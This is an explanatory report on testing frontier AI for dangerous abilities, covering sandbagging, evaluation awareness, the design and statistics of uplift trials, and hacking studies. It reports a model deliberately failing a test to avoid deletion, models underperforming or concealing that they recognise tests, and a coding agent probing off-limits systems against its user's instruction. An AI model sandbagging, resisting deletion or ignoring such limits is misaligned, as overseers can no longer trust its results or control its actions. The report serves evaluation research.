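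A cyber test does not normally give the model a reason to fail, so this result does not imply that sandbagging has lowered any published score. But there is some evidence that models can sandbag without being given a reason. Some of the versions that Khursheed and colleagues had trained to have a consistent character occasionally sandbagged when they had no assigned goal, after inventing one such as getting released. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

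One way to detect sandbagging, suggested by the arithmetic test, is to give a model the same questions with and without the incentive to fail and compare the scores. This works only when the tester controls the incentive, because a model with its own reason to fail would have that reason in both conditions. Testers can also look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, or a late snapshot that does worse than an earlier one.

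Testers can also check transcripts for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic had a model grade 500 randomly chosen transcripts of the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests, and 300 of Mythos 5.1 on cyber tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader could reliably recognise sandbagging, these results would put its rate below about 0.6% in the first group and about 1% in the second, each with 95% confidence. That reliability is a large assumption, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers instruct it to.

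### When the model recognises the test

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. In AISI tests cited by IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who looked only for such disclosures might have thought that the newer model recognised tests less often.

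Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem when testers want to know what a model would choose to do than when they want to know what it can do. A capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model proves its success by retrieving a hidden string from a test system, is obviously an exercise. Recognising this doesn't make the challenge harder, so the score suffers only if the model also has a reason to do badly. But in a test of conduct, a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed their behaviour. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw so much awareness in early snapshots of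 Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more willing to help with harm than it is. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words to examine transcripts its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1. In some of them, the internal activity apparently represented the situation as a fake one designed to test whether the model would refuse, and the model complied anyway. It might have refused if it had treated the request as real.

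Such tools may become more important, because Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. Anthropic used similar tools in its audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

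The objection is reasonable, and it applies to tests of ability too. Testers could run the same cyber tasks with and without obvious signs that the model is being tested. If the model did consistently worse with the signs, that would be fairly direct evidence of sandbagging.

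## How do you measure what a model adds to a person's ability?

Testing a model on its own leaves out the person using it, so researchers measure uplift with randomised controlled trials, a method best known from medicine. They give some people the model and others ordinary tools, set everyone the same task and compare the results. RAND has run such a trial on hacking and other researchers have run them on persuasion, but many of the published trials of dangerous abilities concern biology.

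### Running a trial

Researchers start by deciding whose ability they want to measure. Real attackers won't volunteer, so students or professionals have to stand in for them. Researchers who study novices also need to set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model helped non-experts plan, but not carry out, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. For the biological plans, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a major or minor in the subject. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable participants across the four fields.

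Participants' experience with AI also matters. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. An interviewee from an AI company expected someone who had never used a chatbot to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about the tools. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave all 153 participants four hours of training in using language models before deciding who would get one for the eight-week trial in a real laboratory.

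Researchers should measure each participant's skill, sort the participants into bands by skill, and then randomly assign the people in each band to groups. This keeps the skilled people from all landing in one group by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this for trials with fewer than 500 participants, using separate measures of subject expertise and experience with AI. If participants chose their own group, the keenest might choose the one with the model, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of keenness from the effect of the model.

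The analysis should also count people in the group they started in, whatever they do later. Hong and colleagues counted 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the work. Dropping them from the main analysis could have made one group look better because its weaker members had left.

Some researchers use each person as their own comparison. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had ten participants alternate between working with and without models from one task to the next. This removes differences in talent between the groups, but what someone learns from a model on one task may help them on a later one without it. Gupta and colleagues had one group plan without the model on the first day and revise the same plan with it on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the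 improvement may have come from the extra day's work.

The control group needs realistic tools, usually including web search, but no access to AI. This is hard to enforce. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that anyone can open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get hold of the drug themselves. If control participants cheat, the two groups become more alike and a helpful model looks safer than it is. Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasionally using AI for help with the study, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Other researchers have offered an amnesty at the end of the study, so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

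What a trial measures also depends on which tools the control group may use. In Google DeepMind's baseline, the control group has no AI at all. A trial that gives the control group last year's free model measures only the uplift from the new release, which will usually be smaller.

The model should stay the same throughout a study, but researchers who use a commercial service may not be able to guarantee that. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version.

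Researchers then set a harmless task in place of the dangerous one and decide in advance what counts as success. They register the decision publicly or with a trusted third party. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report only the one that came out as they hoped. Hong and colleagues lowered one success threshold after the laboratory work ended, because the original was unrealistic given the materials supplied. They made the change before they knew which results belonged to which group, so they couldn't have used it to favour either.

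Finally, the people scoring the work should not know who had the model. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them. Written work is harder to disguise. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with models were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists, so a marker might have guessed who had one. Participants always know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try.

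### The formulas

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions: people without the model, the model alone, and people with the model. They call the average performance in these conditions H, AI and HAI. Testing the model alone shows whether people contribute anything or only pass on its answers.

Here is an invented example. Forty people attempt a task without a model and 10 succeed, so H is 25%. Another forty attempt it with a model and 17 succeed, so HAI is 42.5%. The simplest measure of uplift is the difference:

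HAI − H = 42.5% − 25% = 17.5 percentage points

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the *uplift ratio*, U:

U = HAI / H = 42.5 / 25 = 1.7

A U of 1 means that the model makes no difference, and a U below 1 means that people do worse with it. Vaccaro and colleagues also define a *synergy ratio*, S, which compares people using the model with whichever does better alone, the people or the model:

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

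Suppose the model alone succeeds in 60% of attempts. S is then 42.5 / 60, or about 0.71, so the model helps people, but they still do worse than it does by itself. On one molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 25.3% with models, while the best model alone scored 49.2%, which makes S about 0.51. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with models did better than the best model alone, scoring 27.8% against 21.1%. When S is well below 1, a trial with novices probably understates the danger, because a user who trusted the model more, or handed the whole job to an agent, could do better than the participants did.

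The difference and the ratio can give quite different impressions of the same model, as these invented results show.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15 points | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5 |
| 25% | 42.5% | 17.5 points | 1.7 |
| 50% | 90% | 40 points | 1.8 |

If 1,000 people attempted each task, the model in the second row would add four successes and the model in the last row would add 400, but the model in the second row has by far the higher ratio. Four extra successes might matter more than 400 if each of the four could kill thousands of people, so comparing the models requires the ratio, the number of extra successes and some idea of the harm.

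When H is zero, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as a "novel-capability flag", meaning that the model has enabled people to do something they could not do before and calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This is sound if H really is zero, but a small trial can't establish that. If none of 40 control participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, and a model that raised it to 15% would have a U of about 2. One of the Anthropic trials that Vaccaro and colleagues review had only eight people per condition. At that size, a control group with no successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 31%, so whether the trial raised the flag would depend heavily on luck.

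The ratio also has a ceiling when it compares success rates, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning trials around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a U of 5 or more as an example. But U can only reach 5 if at most one person in five succeeds without the model. In the invented trial, where a quarter of the controls succeeded, U would be only 4 even if everyone with the model succeeded.

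Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a ratio has no units, so it allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems. A ratio works well for quantities with a true zero, such as repairs per hour, but badly for a four-option multiple-choice test, on which someone who knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing, so U again cannot exceed 4.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "safe"

The invented trial found a gain of 17.5 points, but a trial of another eighty people would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if the trial were repeated many times. Here it runs from about −3 to +38 points, and the corresponding range for U is about 0.9 to 3.2. The data are therefore compatible with a model that makes people slightly less successful and with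 one that makes them three times as successful.

The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the best estimate is still that the model lets 70% more people succeed, and the interval contains more alarming values than reassuring ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the model gives no uplift.

The trial was too small for the job. A trial's *power* is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. If the true success rates were 25% and 42.5%, a trial with 40 people in each group would detect the gain only about 39% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a power of at least 95%, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

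n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [H(1 − H) + HAI(1 − HAI)] / (HAI − H)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 1.645 from the 95% power. With the invented rates, n is about 184 people per group, or 368 in all. The gain is squared in the denominator, so detecting smaller gains requires much larger groups. A gain half the size would require about 700 people per group.

Few researchers can afford this. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial that split 110 people into two equal groups would detect the invented gain about half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of dangerous abilities, four of which don't state a sample size. One of those four is Anthropic's test of whether Claude Sonnet 4 helped people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. U was 1.7, as in the invented trial, and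 the result was not significant. Without the number of participants, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic had good evidence of a small effect or too few people.

Automated tests can at least use very large samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) estimates that showing a fall in a model's rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model at 80% power. An automated test can run that many prompts, but recruiting that many people is impractical, so trials with human participants can provide little evidence about tasks at which almost everyone fails.

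Researchers disagree somewhat about how strict the tests should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% for novel claims, because early false positives could mislead a young field. This would cut the invented trial's chance of detecting the gain from 39% to about 13%. Reaching 95% power at that level would take about 280 people per group. Gupta and colleagues also used a strict test, with a correction that requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks and want researchers to report results with and without them.

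The strict standard suits a company claiming that its chatbot makes workers more productive, because a mistake would harm those who believe the claim too readily. For dangerous abilities, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, at least if a positive result leads to more testing or stronger safeguards and not to something irreversible.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, argues that statistical power and hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should instead aim for a rich description of how people use the model. It also argues that regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs a single answer. But developers do make roughly this kind of decision when they judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Description helps to explain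 a result, but watching a few people closely will not show how many more people would succeed with the model.

### Showing that a gain is small

A developer who wants to claim that a model gives little uplift needs a different test, called an *equivalence test*. Researchers first set a margin, which is the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. They then calculate the 95% interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies within the margin, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes. Many researchers instead use a 90% interval, which corresponds to two separate tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

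If the margin in the invented trial were 10 points, the trial would not show that the model's effect is small, because the interval extends to 38 points. It would not show that the model is dangerous either, so the trial would need more people.

A result can also pass both kinds of test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines whether the software around a model changes its scores on safety tests, and treats scores within two percentage points of each other as equivalent. One type of software had an effect that was statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent. The effect was probably real, but too small to affect a decision about release.

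For safety, only the upper end of the interval matters, because a model that makes attackers less successful is not a concern. Even so, if 25% of people succeed without the model and the model truly adds nothing, a trial would need roughly 400 people per group to have a 95% chance of showing that the gain is below 10 points. If the model truly adds 5 points, which is still within the margin, the trial would need about 1,700 per group. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes a similar increase in a comparison of two training methods. Twelve runs of each method would probably be enough to establish equivalence if the two performed identically, but about 42 would be needed if they differed by just over half the margin.

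Someone also has to choose the margin, because statistics can't determine how large a gain is acceptable. Ten extra successes per hundred attempts might be tolerable for defacing websites but not for shutting down a power grid. The published thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for cyberattack and manipulation don't state a largest acceptable gain in this form. Gupta and colleagues required an improvement to be statistically significant and amount to at least 10% of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. This is a clear rule for declaring a model dangerous but a poor one for declaring it safe, because a large gain that isn't statistically significant fails it, just as no gain would.

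### Two biology trials with different answers

Trials by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Both tested models available in mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but their conclusions seem opposite.

In the laboratory, novices worked without guidance on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus, using harmless materials. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). U was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

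The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The work proved much harder than expected, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result also shows why the ratio and the difference should be reported together. The same counts give an interval of roughly −10 to +7 points for the difference, which rules out a gain of 10 points, but the interval for the ratio could not rule out that the model more than doubled the number of successful novices.

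Other outcomes from the same trial were more favourable to the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, although the differences were not significant in the full sample. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models seem to have helped people start the work and get further through it, but seldom to finish it. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

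Zhang and colleagues gave their 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some of them. They report that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) with and without a model. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so U was nearer 3.4. In the invented trial, the odds ratio would be 2.2, although U is only 1.7. Readers who mistake the odds ratio for U will overestimate the uplift.

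A U of 3.4 is still a large effect. Some of it may be due to the incentives, since most participants in the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers reasonably expected this to discourage cheating, but it may also have led the control group to give up on long web searches sooner than a determined attacker would.

The two trials also differed in their participants and tasks, so nobody can attribute the whole contrast in outcomes to one cause. But the most obvious explanation is that a model can answer questions about laboratory work for someone much more easily than it can do the work. If so, the computer-based trial is probably the better guide to hacking and propaganda, where the model's output can be most of the finished product. The laboratory trial gives reason not to use a knowledge test to predict success at anything that requires hands,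 materials or other people.

### The stand-in task

Researchers can't ask participants to attack a hospital or deceive an electorate, so every uplift trial depends on how well its stand-in task resembles the real thing. Hong and colleagues made theirs easier than a real attack by supplying equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and by not requiring participants to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. A stand-in can also be too narrow. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed that finding no uplift on one route to a harm does not rule out uplift on untested routes. For example, a model that is useless for breaking through a company's firewall might still be excellent at writing an email that persuades an employee to give the attacker access.

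Small details of a test's design can also affect the result. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, the only benchmark on which models gave no advantage. The researchers had given both groups the published paper that described the key method. They suspect that novices therefore mainly had to read the paper instead of searching for the right method, a search in which a model might have helped a great deal.

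Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to choose stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Experts would rate every task on a set of characteristics, such as its complexity, the knowledge and tools it requires and how easily others could detect it. Their example uses 18 ratings. A formula would then combine the ratings into a similarity score for any two tasks. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. They could then trust a new stand-in if it were at least that similar to the dangerous task.

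The proposal would make researchers explain why they think a stand-in is a good one, but its standards are loose and not quite consistent. In the main text, Vaccaro and colleagues ask that performance on the stand-in account for more than 25% of the variation in performance on other tasks, but in the appendix they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which would account for only about 6%. The appendix's illustrative formula gives an 88% probability that the stand-in is valid when two tasks have a similarity of 0.78, as in its worked example, but still gives 68% when the similarity is zero. They say they assumed these values, and real data might produce a formula that better distinguishes valid stand-ins from invalid ones.

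Collecting the data is the harder problem, because checking a stand-in directly would mean measuring uplift on the dangerous task, which the stand-in was meant to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking it against similar but acceptable tasks. For example, a researcher could test whether uplift on a simple practice network predicts uplift on a realistic one. Researchers would still have to use judgement to extend the result from the realistic network to a real company whose staff defend against attacks.

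### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A large trial can take months, and by the time the results arrive the developer may have released another model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose estimating uplift from benchmarks, the standard tests that a model can take without human participants. Researchers would collect the results of past uplift trials along with the benchmark scores of the models involved, and fit an equation of this form:

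U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight showing how much uplift tends to rise with that score. For cyberattacks, the benchmarks might cover general programming and exploit writing. A developer could put a new model's scores into the equation and get an estimate of U within hours. Human trials would then serve as spot checks, or as a follow-up when the estimate crossed a preset level.

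This could work for small updates to a model that researchers have already tested with people. It is riskier for a major new model, whose scores may lie outside the range of the data. It also can't handle an infinite U, the most worrying result, because this kind of equation can't be fitted to an infinite value. The weights would also depend on the outcome. By mid-2025, leading models were already beating experts on several biology benchmarks, yet the novices in Hong and colleagues' study finished the laboratory work no more often with them than without.

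Researchers also have very little data to fit the equation to. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of public evaluations contains nine numerical values of U, all for biological threats, from five evaluations with different tasks and scoring methods. The only cyber evaluation in the review, a Meta study with 62 volunteers, has no published value of U.

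## Do chatbots help unskilled people break into computer systems?

In July 2024 Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which reports a trial of whether a chatbot running its new model, Llama 3 405B, made people better at hacking. The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees. Half had experience of attacking computer systems and counted as experts. The other half counted as novices, although they all had technical backgrounds. Each person spent an hour trying to take over a practice computer using ordinary web search, then an hour on a different computer with the chatbot. The researchers divided each attack into four phases: scanning the target, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and gaining full administrative control.

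The 31 novices completed a total of 32 phases without the chatbot and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. No novice gained full control of a computer in either hour. With only 31 novices, however, the true success rate with the chatbot could have been as high as about 9%.

Everyone used the chatbot in the second hour, so practice from the first hour could have made it look more useful than it was. Wan and colleagues randomised which computer came first, but that only deals with differences in difficulty between the two computers. Other problems could have made the chatbot look less useful. Some sessions overran into people's meetings, and one participant sat through long answers without interrupting in case the observers wanted the complete text.

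Of the 31 novices, 22 felt that they had learned faster or more efficiently with the chatbot. But across the trial, people's opinions of the chatbot had almost no correlation with how much time it saved them, so a survey would have been a poor substitute for measuring performance.

### RAND's randomised trial

AISI later commissioned RAND to run a larger trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, giving a randomly chosen half access to AI. RAND sorted participants by skill and reported separate results for novices and for "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Participants used the models as chatbots, not as agents. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and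 Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading from the start of an intrusion to its final goal. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who finished by 5 points. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, even with eight hours to work on them.

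Most estimates of how much AI helped people finish a whole chain were not statistically significant. This is unsurprising given the small sample. If novices made up half of the participants, about 40 of them had AI and about 40 did not, which is too few to detect an 18-point gain reliably. The difference between the gains for novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe it as limited evidence that novices benefit more.

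The results on the harder chains rule out a very large gain. If 2025 chatbots had enabled even a third of the novices to finish a hard chain, RAND would have seen it.

AI may also have saved time. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either, and they include only people who finished, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups with and without AI are alike. If the chatbot helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up, those novices would probably be slow, and including them would make the chatbot appear to save less time than it actually saved individual participants.

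### Help in starting and help in execution

AI helped RAND's novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the chatbot gave people some of the basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every task in the chain.

An invented example shows how the two differ. A hundred novices attempt a chain of four steps. Without a model, 40 pass the first step, and half of those who reach each later step pass it. One model doubles the number who pass the first step but leaves the pass rates at later steps unchanged. Another makes novices 25% more likely to pass each step.

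| | Pass step 1 | Pass step 2 | Pass step 3 | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Help in starting | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Help in execution | 50 | 31 | 20 | 12 |

Helping people start doubles the number who finish, even though the later steps are no easier. But if none of these novices could do the last step, helping them start would produce no extra successes. That would fit RAND's results, with a gain on the easiest chain and almost none on the others.

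The distinction affects how to respond to the risk. If chatbots mostly help people to start, the main danger is more attackers, who use familiar methods and are slower to give up. Aguirre and colleagues at RAND therefore advise AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and companies to keep repairing known weaknesses and to expect more persistent intruders.

RAND's evidence for the distinction has a weakness, though. A comparison of the two groups on a late step includes only the people who got that far, and a chatbot that helps with the first step lets less skilled people reach the later ones. Their failures could hide some help the chatbot gives with execution. To measure that help separately, researchers could start some participants halfway along the chain, with the earlier steps already done, and randomly assign access to AI at that point.

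Other studies offer some support for the idea that models help people to start. In Meta's trial, novices completed some phases faster with the chatbot, but those phases would not have taken them much longer without it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one of its two authors, a computer science student who had worked in IT for about six years but had never tried hacking. Over almost a year, she used a system that connects language models to security tools. The authors conclude that it made starting easier by giving her an overview, a structure and guidance. With only one participant, nobody can tell how much of her progress came from the system and how much from a year of practice.

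### What difference did refusals make?

In RAND's trial, half of the people in the AI group had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. About one in five of the group therefore spent part of the session arguing with the chatbot or rephrasing their questions.

The trial thus tested models with at least some of their safeguards on. This is the right way to predict what a curious beginner could do with an ordinary subscription, but it probably understates what the same beginner could do with a helpful-only model or an open-weight model stripped of its refusals. The newest models in the trial dated from August 2025. AISI puts the best open-weight models only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so comparable ability was probably available for anyone to download by the time RAND published its results in May 2026.

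The size of the understatement is hard to estimate. Comparing people who met refusals with people who didn't would not give a reliable estimate, because those who got further into an attack had more chances to ask for things a model would refuse. Adding a third randomly assigned group that used a helpful-only version of the same model would have allowed a direct estimate.

Refusals probably don't fully explain the modest results. Meta gave its participants an "unmoderated" version of Llama 3 and also found no significant uplift, though Llama 3 was a weaker model and may still have refused some requests because of its training.

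### An agent takes the same test

In June 2026 RAND published a follow-up that makes the trial's main result look out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model write and run commands on the user's computer. They used two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the whole exercise cost less than $20 in model fees. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person had to monitor the agent, but only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

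In the earlier trial, novices and technical people spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges with a chatbot, and almost all of them failed. The agent finished the same challenges in an eighth of that time or less. It was a public product, not a helpful-only version, so anyone who could install it could have tried the same thing. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that attacks that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025 are now broadly accessible, and that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems already or will be able to very soon.

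In the 2025 trial, novices with a chatbot could seldom complete a difficult attack. The cause may have been the limits of the model, the limits of the person, or the difficulty of passing instructions from one to the other. An agent almost completely removes the last two. If a novice only has to state a goal and restart a stalled program, a trial in which novices copied commands out of a chat window is weak evidence of what novices can do now.

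The follow-up was not a randomised comparison. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, knowing far more about the challenges than a novice would, and they had no control group working at the same time. They also replaced both the 2025 models with 2026 ones and the chatbot with an agent, so the follow-up can't show which change mattered more. A newer model in an ordinary chat window might also have helped novices a great deal. Researchers could separate the effects by randomly giving novices the same model as a chatbot, the same model as an agent, or neither.

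The agent's successes were also not all independent. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. They warn that an agent might do the same on a real network whose owner had not fully cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. This reuse is also a fault in the test, because that model had an easier task than the participants in the original trial. It probably does not change the overall conclusion, since some model had to make the earlier progress, but it makes the times and costs less reliable.

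The targets were also passive, with nobody watching for the intrusion or trying to stop it, and AI may be helping defenders too. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, even though that would make the tests much more complex and expensive. Agents have improved further since then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten AISI's hardest cyber range.

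In at least one reported case outside the laboratory, a novice used agents to breach 14 companies, though the attacker's own work had some serious flaws (Fadilpašić, 2026, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*).

### Why people get less out of a chatbot

A 24-hour capture-the-flag hacking contest at an American university helps explain why an agent might do so much better than a person with a chatbot. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 of the 95 competitors an AI assistant and analysed the 2,299 messages in their chats. The 17 challenges were new, so no model could have learned the solutions from the internet.

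The competitors' own prompting, rather than the model's reasoning, often limited them. Novices tended to write vague requests that left out technical details the model needed. Some went "answer shopping", repeating much the same question in the hope of a better reply. Many teams had planned to work alongside the assistant but began handing it whole tasks as time ran short. Experience with AI could partly make up for inexperience in security. People who knew little about such contests but a lot about using AI achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges.

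Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. An agent writes its own instructions as it goes, so a badly worded question from a person can't delay it for long. The best of the 12 agents, each a combination of model and software, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32 to run. Agents with weaker models did poorly. The contest had no control group, so it can't show how much the chatbot helped anyone, but the results suggest that people can get much less out of a model than it can achieve alone.

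Few security professionals still rely mainly on chat. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Of the 159 who had used language models for this work in the past year, 54% mainly used general coding agents such as Claude Code, and 9% mainly used a chat window. Almost all of the respondents appeared to be in mainland China, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, trials that give people only a chatbot are probably measuring a way of working that many practitioners no longer rely on.

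### What a person adds to an agent

Yu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of an agent with 40 people who had experience of penetration testing. They paired people by skill and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They chose that model partly because safety refusals seldom interrupted it. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network, which had one part reachable from outside and a protected part behind it.

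Experts scored each weakness that a participant demonstrated, giving more points for more serious ones. People with the agent averaged 66 points, about 2.5 times the average of 27 for those without it. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent did better. The difference was even larger in the protected part of the network, where 13 of the 20 people with the agent got results, compared with 3 of the 20 without it.

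The researchers also let the agent work alone once, with the same model and the same eight hours. It scored 76 points, slightly more than the average for people using it, but never got into the protected part of the network. Whether people helped the agent therefore depends on the measure. The average person lowered its score a little, but the agent seems to have needed people to get into the protected part. A single run is thin evidence, though, of what the agent would usually do alone.

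Judging from the records, people seem to have helped by redirecting the agent when it got stuck. The agent working alone kept attacking one application and found many weaknesses in it, but none led further into the network. Of the 13 people who reached the protected network, 12 used a different way in, and at least one of them first had to steer the agent away from that application. Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but it got in after the participant told it to explore more widely. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

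Telling an agent to keep going takes no experience, but choosing a better target probably does. A novice with an agent might do well where persistence is enough and badly where somebody has to recognise a dead end. Yu and colleagues can't test this, because even their least experienced participants had done practical penetration-testing projects. RAND's follow-up can't test it either, because it used simple prompts but included no novices.

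The agent also made people less careful about what they attacked. Yu and colleagues had told everyone which systems were off limits, but 15 of the 20 people with the agent tested forbidden systems at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The agent sometimes tested these systems after its user had told it not to. A criminal would not mind this, but a novice experimenting with an agent could do more damage than they intended.

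### Do weaker or stronger hackers gain more?

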